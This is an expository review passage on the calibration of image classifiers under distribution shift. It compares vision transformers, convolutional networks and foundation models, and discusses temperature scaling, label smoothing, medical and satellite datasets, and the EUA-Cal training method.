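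### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer

A convolutional network scans an image with small pattern detectors, so its early layers respond only to local detail. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and can combine information from distant patches in its first layer. MLP-Mixer also works on patches but combines them with fully connected layers.

Minderer and colleagues compared vision transformers and MLP-Mixer with several families of convolutional networks on clean ImageNet photographs and on the corrupted ones in ImageNet-C. They also used three natural shifts, in which the images differ because of how people made or selected them: the new photographs of ImageNet-V2, the artistic renditions of ImageNet-R and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. ECE generally rose with the severity of the corruption, but more slowly for vision transformers and MLP-Mixer than for the other families.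 This was true before and after temperature scaling on clean images.

On clean images, the larger networks in a family tended to have a slightly higher ECE than the smaller ones, as Guo and colleagues had found. Under strong corruption, the larger networks had a lower ECE in most families.

Minderer and colleagues compared network designs and found that the families that best combined accuracy and calibration on clean photographs also did so on the natural shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had found that good calibration on clean images did not reliably predict good calibration under shift, but they compared methods such as dropout and temperature scaling on the same network design.

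The amount of pretraining data does not seem to explain the differences in calibration between model families. Minderer and colleagues pretrained ResNets on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and applied temperature scaling. The ECE of a 50-layer network barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185), and that of a larger network showed no steady trend (0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236). They therefore suspect that architecture matters most, though they did not train models that differed only in whether they used convolutions. These measurements come from clean images, so more pretraining data could still improve calibration under shift.

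They also considered which model to choose when one is more accurate and the other is better calibrated. In their test, a system rejects a fixed share of its least confident predictions. Each rejection carries a fixed penalty, and each remaining error carries a larger one. They compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every ratio of the two penalties they tried, as long as the system rejected no more than 70% of the images. But when the share of rejections is fixed, the total penalty depends only on accuracy and on the order of the confidences. The test therefore gives little information about a system that acts on the confidence values themselves.

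### Underconfidence on clean photographs

Hekler and colleagues tested six pretrained or fully trained ImageNet models. The three they counted as older were a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and a Swin Transformer, which first compares patches within small windows. The three newer ones were ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that borrows design ideas from transformers, and BEiT and EVA, two transformers whose pretraining included filling in hidden parts of images. The test sets were clean ImageNet photographs and 97 shifted versions: 19 corruptions at five severities each, plus ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A.

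On clean photographs, the newer models were more accurate but had a higher ECE. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the vision transformer. Reliability diagrams showed that the newer models were underconfident.

Hekler and colleagues describe this as a growing trade-off between accuracy and calibration, but a single temperature removes most of it. Temperature scaling lowered ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the vision transformer's to 0.021, so ConvNeXt, the more accurate model, was then also slightly better calibrated. Its ECE had been high mainly because its confidences were consistently too low, which is the easiest kind of calibration error to correct.

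Under the shift to ImageNet-V2, the newer models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-C, the newer models' ECE fell as the corruption became more severe, even though their accuracy also fell. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy dropped much further, the older models' ECE rose sharply, while the newer models' hardly changed.

### How a shift can cancel underconfidence

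These results are easier to understand with signed gaps. Suppose a model is underconfident by 0.09 on clean images, and temperature scaling brings this gap to zero. If a shift adds the same amount to the gap of both versions, the results are:

| Added by the shift | Gap without correction | Gap with correction | Change in the size of the gap due to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.09 |
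| 0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.03 |
| 0.07 | −0.02 | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| 0.15 | +0.06 | +0.15 | +0.09 |

A shift that adds 0.07 to the gap makes the uncorrected model look better calibrated than it was on clean images, and the corrected model look worse. An older model that starts at +0.03 would move to +0.10. The shift changes the gap by the same amount in all three models, but they start from different gaps.

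If a model is underconfident by u on clean images, correcting this increases the size of the gap under any shift that raises confidence relative to accuracy by more than u/2 (0.045 in the example). The increase grows with the shift, reaches u when the shift adds u, and stays at u for larger shifts.

Correction fitted on clean images made EVA's calibration worse under shift. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at severity 4 of ImageNet-C and by 0.034 at severity 5. Three calibrators more flexible than temperature scaling, including isotonic regression and splines, also raised it at both severities. EVA's ECE rose after correction even on ImageNet-V2. For ConvNeXt, correction helped on ImageNet-V2 but did harm on ImageNet-A. For the ResNet and the vision transformer, correction mostly kept helping under shift, though less on ImageNet-A.

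The newer models' initial underconfidence explains only part of their advantage under shift. Hekler and colleagues found that shifts also raised confidence relative to accuracy less in these models than in older ones. Even after correction on clean images, which removes most of the initial underconfidence, the newer models had a lower ECE under severe shift. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even on the most severe shifts. Hekler and colleagues therefore recommend it, together with temperature scaling, when reliable confidence is important.

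The table relies on the simplifying assumption that a shift adds the same amount to both versions. When a model is underconfident, the fitted temperature is below 1, which raises some confidences more than others. With two classes, a temperature of 0.7 raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.96 and a confidence of 0.75 to 0.83. If the shift lowers many confidences from around 0.90 to around 0.75, the correction adds more to the gap than it did on clean images, and the harm can exceed the original underconfidence.

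### Label smoothing and deliberate underconfidence

Minderer and colleagues had described the same effect in 2021. One model family they tested, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, was strongly underconfident on clean images, and its ECE improved under corruption. They warned that such a model is not better calibrated in general, and that its bias helps only under a strong shift. After temperature scaling on clean images, its ECE rose with corruption severity, as it did for every other family.

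They suspected label smoothing, because this was the only family in their study trained with it. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 for the true class. Label smoothing lowers this target and spreads the remainder over all C classes:

target = (1 − λ) · label + λ / C

Here the label is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. With ten classes and λ = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. A network that matches these targets has a confidence of 0.91 even on images it always classifies correctly, so it is underconfident by 0.09 on them.

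Minderer and colleagues trained EfficientNets with different amounts of smoothing and measured their ECE on ImageNet-C. Without temperature scaling, some smoothing was always better than none, but the best amount depended on the severity of the corruption. With temperature scaling, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every severity. Smoothing thus mainly lowered confidence, as temperature scaling can, but by an amount not fitted to data. Hekler and colleagues list architecture, pretraining data, augmentation and regularization as possible causes of underconfidence in their newer models, but did not isolate which was responsible.

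Someone who knows how strong a shift will be could deliberately choose a temperature that is about right for the shifted images but too high for clean ones. The classifier would then be underconfident whenever the shift does not occur. Suppose a hospital sends every scan with a confidence below 0.90 to a physician. If the classifier is underconfident by 0.09, a scan at 0.89 confidence has about a 98% chance of being classified correctly, so the physician rereads many scans that didn't need it.

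### Results that did not carry over to medical images

Hekler and colleagues repeated part of their study on four medical datasets: 780 breast ultrasound images, about 5,600 chest X-rays of children, about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions and about 109,000 retinal scans. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, the ResNet and the vision transformer, starting from their ImageNet weights. They first trained only a new final layer, then the whole network, with smaller steps for the early layers.

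The two convolutional networks, ConvNeXt and the ResNet, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four datasets, whereas the study by Minderer and colleagues found strong results for transformers on ImageNet. Temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable corrections, although isotonic regression and splines had done better on clean ImageNet photographs. These more flexible methods may need more held-out images than a small medical dataset can provide.

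Hekler and colleagues applied 15 corruptions to the skin images, some specific to skin photography, such as black corners or written characters. ECE rose with the error rate for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, whose ECE had fallen on corrupted ImageNet photographs. Both experiments used the same architectures, so architecture alone cannot explain the fall in ECE on ImageNet. Hekler and colleagues attribute that fall to training, especially extensive pretraining on images similar to the test images.

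ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE on the corrupted skin images, well below the older ResNet's. BEiT's ECE rose the least, but from a higher starting point. A hospital would usually prefer ConvNeXt to BEiT, because the calibration error itself matters more to it than the increase. However, the evidence on shift covers only one of the four medical datasets, and the corruptions were artificial.

### Eight tasks with natural shifts

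Roschewitz and colleagues tested natural shifts on a larger scale, with 420 trained models and eight classification tasks:

| Dataset | Classes | What differs in the shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Living17 | 17 | subtypes within each class |
| Entity30 | 30 | subtypes within each class |
| iWildCam, wildlife photographs | 182 | location, class frequencies |
| DomainNet | 345 | kind of image, such as drawings instead of photographs; class frequencies |
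| CameLyon, tissue slides | 2 | staining |
| EMBED, mammograms | 4 | scanner |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | scanner, patients, disease prevalence |
| Retinal photographs | 5 | equipment, patients, disease prevalence |

Class frequencies change in four of the eight tasks, so these shifts are not pure covariate shifts.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained six network designs from scratch for each task. They also fine-tuned foundation models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. For the medical tasks, they added BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for biomedical images. The fine-tuned models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both clean and shifted images and with every calibration strategy. This is compatible with the finding that more pretraining images hardly changed ECE, because all the ResNets in that experiment had been pretrained on at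 least 1.3 million images, while Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none.

One study combined five training losses with ten corrections applied after training. One of the losses used label smoothing, and another used entropy regularization, which rewards the network for spreading its probability over more classes. Without a later correction, a loss that combined both gave the best calibrated probabilities under shift. With a correction, the special losses were no longer necessary.

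For single models, the most effective correction under shift was to add a few unrelated images, here photographs of textures, to the calibration set. This helped with every calibrator tested, from temperature scaling to the energy-based method EBS.

Ensembling improved calibration on both clean and shifted images, and ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results overall. Correcting each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift than correcting the average. Rahaman and Thiery recommend the opposite order, but they tested it mainly on clean images. Unrelated calibration images helped single models but worsened the balance between clean and shifted calibration in ensembles.

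The sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy may explain several of these findings. Label smoothing and entropy regularization lower confidence. Including unrelated images, such as photographs of textures, when fitting a calibrator should also lower confidence, because no class is correct for them. These reductions help offset the rise in confidence relative to accuracy under shift. Averaging calibrated members already makes an ensemble underconfident on clean images, so adding unrelated images may lower its confidence too far.

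This would also explain why Roschewitz and colleagues often found that better calibration under shift came with worse calibration on clean images. Foundation models and ensembles are more useful because they improved both. If a classifier receives mostly ordinary images, slightly worse calibration on these can outweigh a large improvement on rare shifted ones. For example, if 95% of the images are ordinary and their ECE rises from 0.02 to 0.05, the weighted average ECE rises even if the ECE on the other 5% falls from 0.25 to 0.10.

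### Satellite images

*Beyond Accuracy*, the August 2026 study of satellite images, shows that pretraining on images from the right field does not guarantee better calibration under shift. The study compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features. Eight had been pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, and one used random filters. The encoders stayed frozen, and only a linear layer on top learned the task. These are the average ECEs over four classification datasets:

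| Test images | Satellite pretraining | General pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Artificial cloud, severity 3 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

The encoders pretrained on satellite images had higher ECE than those pretrained on ordinary photographs for every corruption at every severity, and almost all the encoders became overconfident. The two groups were about equally accurate on clean images, and the satellite encoders were no more accurate on corrupted ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretraining images, because the groups also differ in architecture, size and training. In particular, pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes blurred and recoloured images, which may prepare an encoder for these tests.

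The features of the satellite encoders changed less under corruption than those of the general encoders. On a scale where 1 means that the arrangement of the images in feature space is unchanged, the satellite encoders averaged about 0.82 and the general ones about 0.61. Images that moved far in feature space but were still misclassified with over 90% confidence made up about 14% of the test images for satellite encoders and 6% for the others. This fits the idea behind feature collapse, but it is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, had stable features and yet the fewest confident errors of this kind.

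The encoders' ranking by ECE on clean images was almost unrelated to their ranking at cloud severity 3 (rank correlation 0.07). Minderer and colleagues had found a much more stable ranking. Sampling noise may have determined part of the clean ranking in the satellite study, because the clean ECEs were all between 0.020 and 0.064 and three of the four test sets had only about 1,000 images.

At cloud severity 3, temperature scaling on clean images barely changed the satellite encoders' average ECE and raised that of the general encoders from 0.241 to 0.251. These averages hide large effects in opposite directions:

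| Encoder | Clean ECE | ECE, cloud severity 3 | Change from temperature scaling, severity 1 | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prithvi (satellite) | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.065 | −0.066 | −0.057 |
| Swin-Tiny (general) | 0.064 | 0.09 | −0.011 | +0.069 | +0.083 |

Prithvi and Swin-Tiny had nearly the same ECE on clean images, but under heavy cloud temperature scaling helped Prithvi and harmed Swin-Tiny, probably because Prithvi was overconfident on clean images and Swin-Tiny was underconfident. Swin-Tiny was also the best calibrated encoder from cloud severity 2 onwards, which fits the same explanation. At severity 5, temperature scaling raised Swin-Tiny's ECE by 0.083, which is more than its clean ECE of 0.064. This can happen when the temperature raises confidence more on shifted images than on clean ones. It is therefore worth checking whether the fitted temperature is above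 or below 1 before applying temperature scaling to a model that may face a shift.

Using a Gaussian process as the last layer roughly halved the signed error under severe cloud but raised the ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. The methods that Roschewitz and colleagues tested also improved calibration under shift but worsened it on clean images.

Under heavy corruption, rejecting the least confident 10% of predictions hardly raised accuracy on the rest. The excess area under the risk-coverage curve (E-AURC) rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at cloud severity 3, so confidence also became much worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Temperature scaling cannot fix this, because it only slightly changes the order of the predictions.

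### Keeping the uncertainty of an early model

In October 2026, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, proposed a training method called EUA-Cal. It starts from the observation that ECE on held-out images often reaches its minimum early in training and then rises, while accuracy improves only a little more. The method uses the early network as a reference:

1. Train the network normally up to an early epoch (pass through the training data), chosen with held-out images. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this was epoch 60 of 200.
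2. Save a frozen copy. For each training image, record the copy's class probabilities, and calculate a second set of probabilities from how similar the image's features are to the average features of each class.
3. Train for the full number of epochs with two penalties added to the usual loss. They grow as the network's probabilities move away from the two recorded sets.

The first penalty has a simple effect on the probability that training aims for. If the early copy gave the true class a probability p and the penalty has weight α, the usual loss and this penalty together are lowest when the network gives the true class

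(1 + α · p) / (1 + α)

With α = 0.2, this is 0.998 for an image with p = 0.99 and 0.95 for one with p = 0.70. The penalty therefore works like label smoothing with a different strength for each image. It lowers confidence mainly on images that were difficult for the early network, while ordinary label smoothing lowers it on all images.

A ResNet-50 gave these results on clean images:

| Dataset | ECE, ordinary training | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, EUA-Cal | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, EUA-Cal |
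|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.5% | 94.6% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.2% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 76.8% | 77.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.5% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 64.5% | 65.3% |

Using a later, more accurate copy of the network instead of the early one raised the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 1.3% to 6.2%. Both versions used the same two penalties, so this supports the claim that the early network's uncertainty improves calibration.

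The image comparisons leave out temperature scaling and ensembles, the most obvious alternatives. Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling gave a different ResNet about the same ECE on CIFAR-100 as EUA-Cal, without retraining. EUA-Cal would be more useful if its advantage persisted under shift. Xie and colleagues report that it has a lower ECE than most of the other training methods at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. Their ECE curves do not show whether the networks were over- or underconfident, so it is unclear whether EUA-Cal makes confidence respond better to corruption or mainly starts from a lower confidence.

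### No tests on rotated images

None of these five studies reports a rotation test. *Beyond Accuracy* lists rotation among the changes it did not test, and the other four cover corruptions, new image collections, and changes of equipment, population or image style. Their model rankings may not hold for rotated images, just as CLIP's small accuracy lead on upright digits did not hold at larger angles.

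Satellite images would suit such a test because a view from above has no natural upright direction. A field or a harbour keeps its correct label at every angle, unlike a 6, which becomes a 9 when turned upside down. Quarter turns would also avoid interpolation and empty corners, so any change in the confidence gap would have to come from the new orientation.
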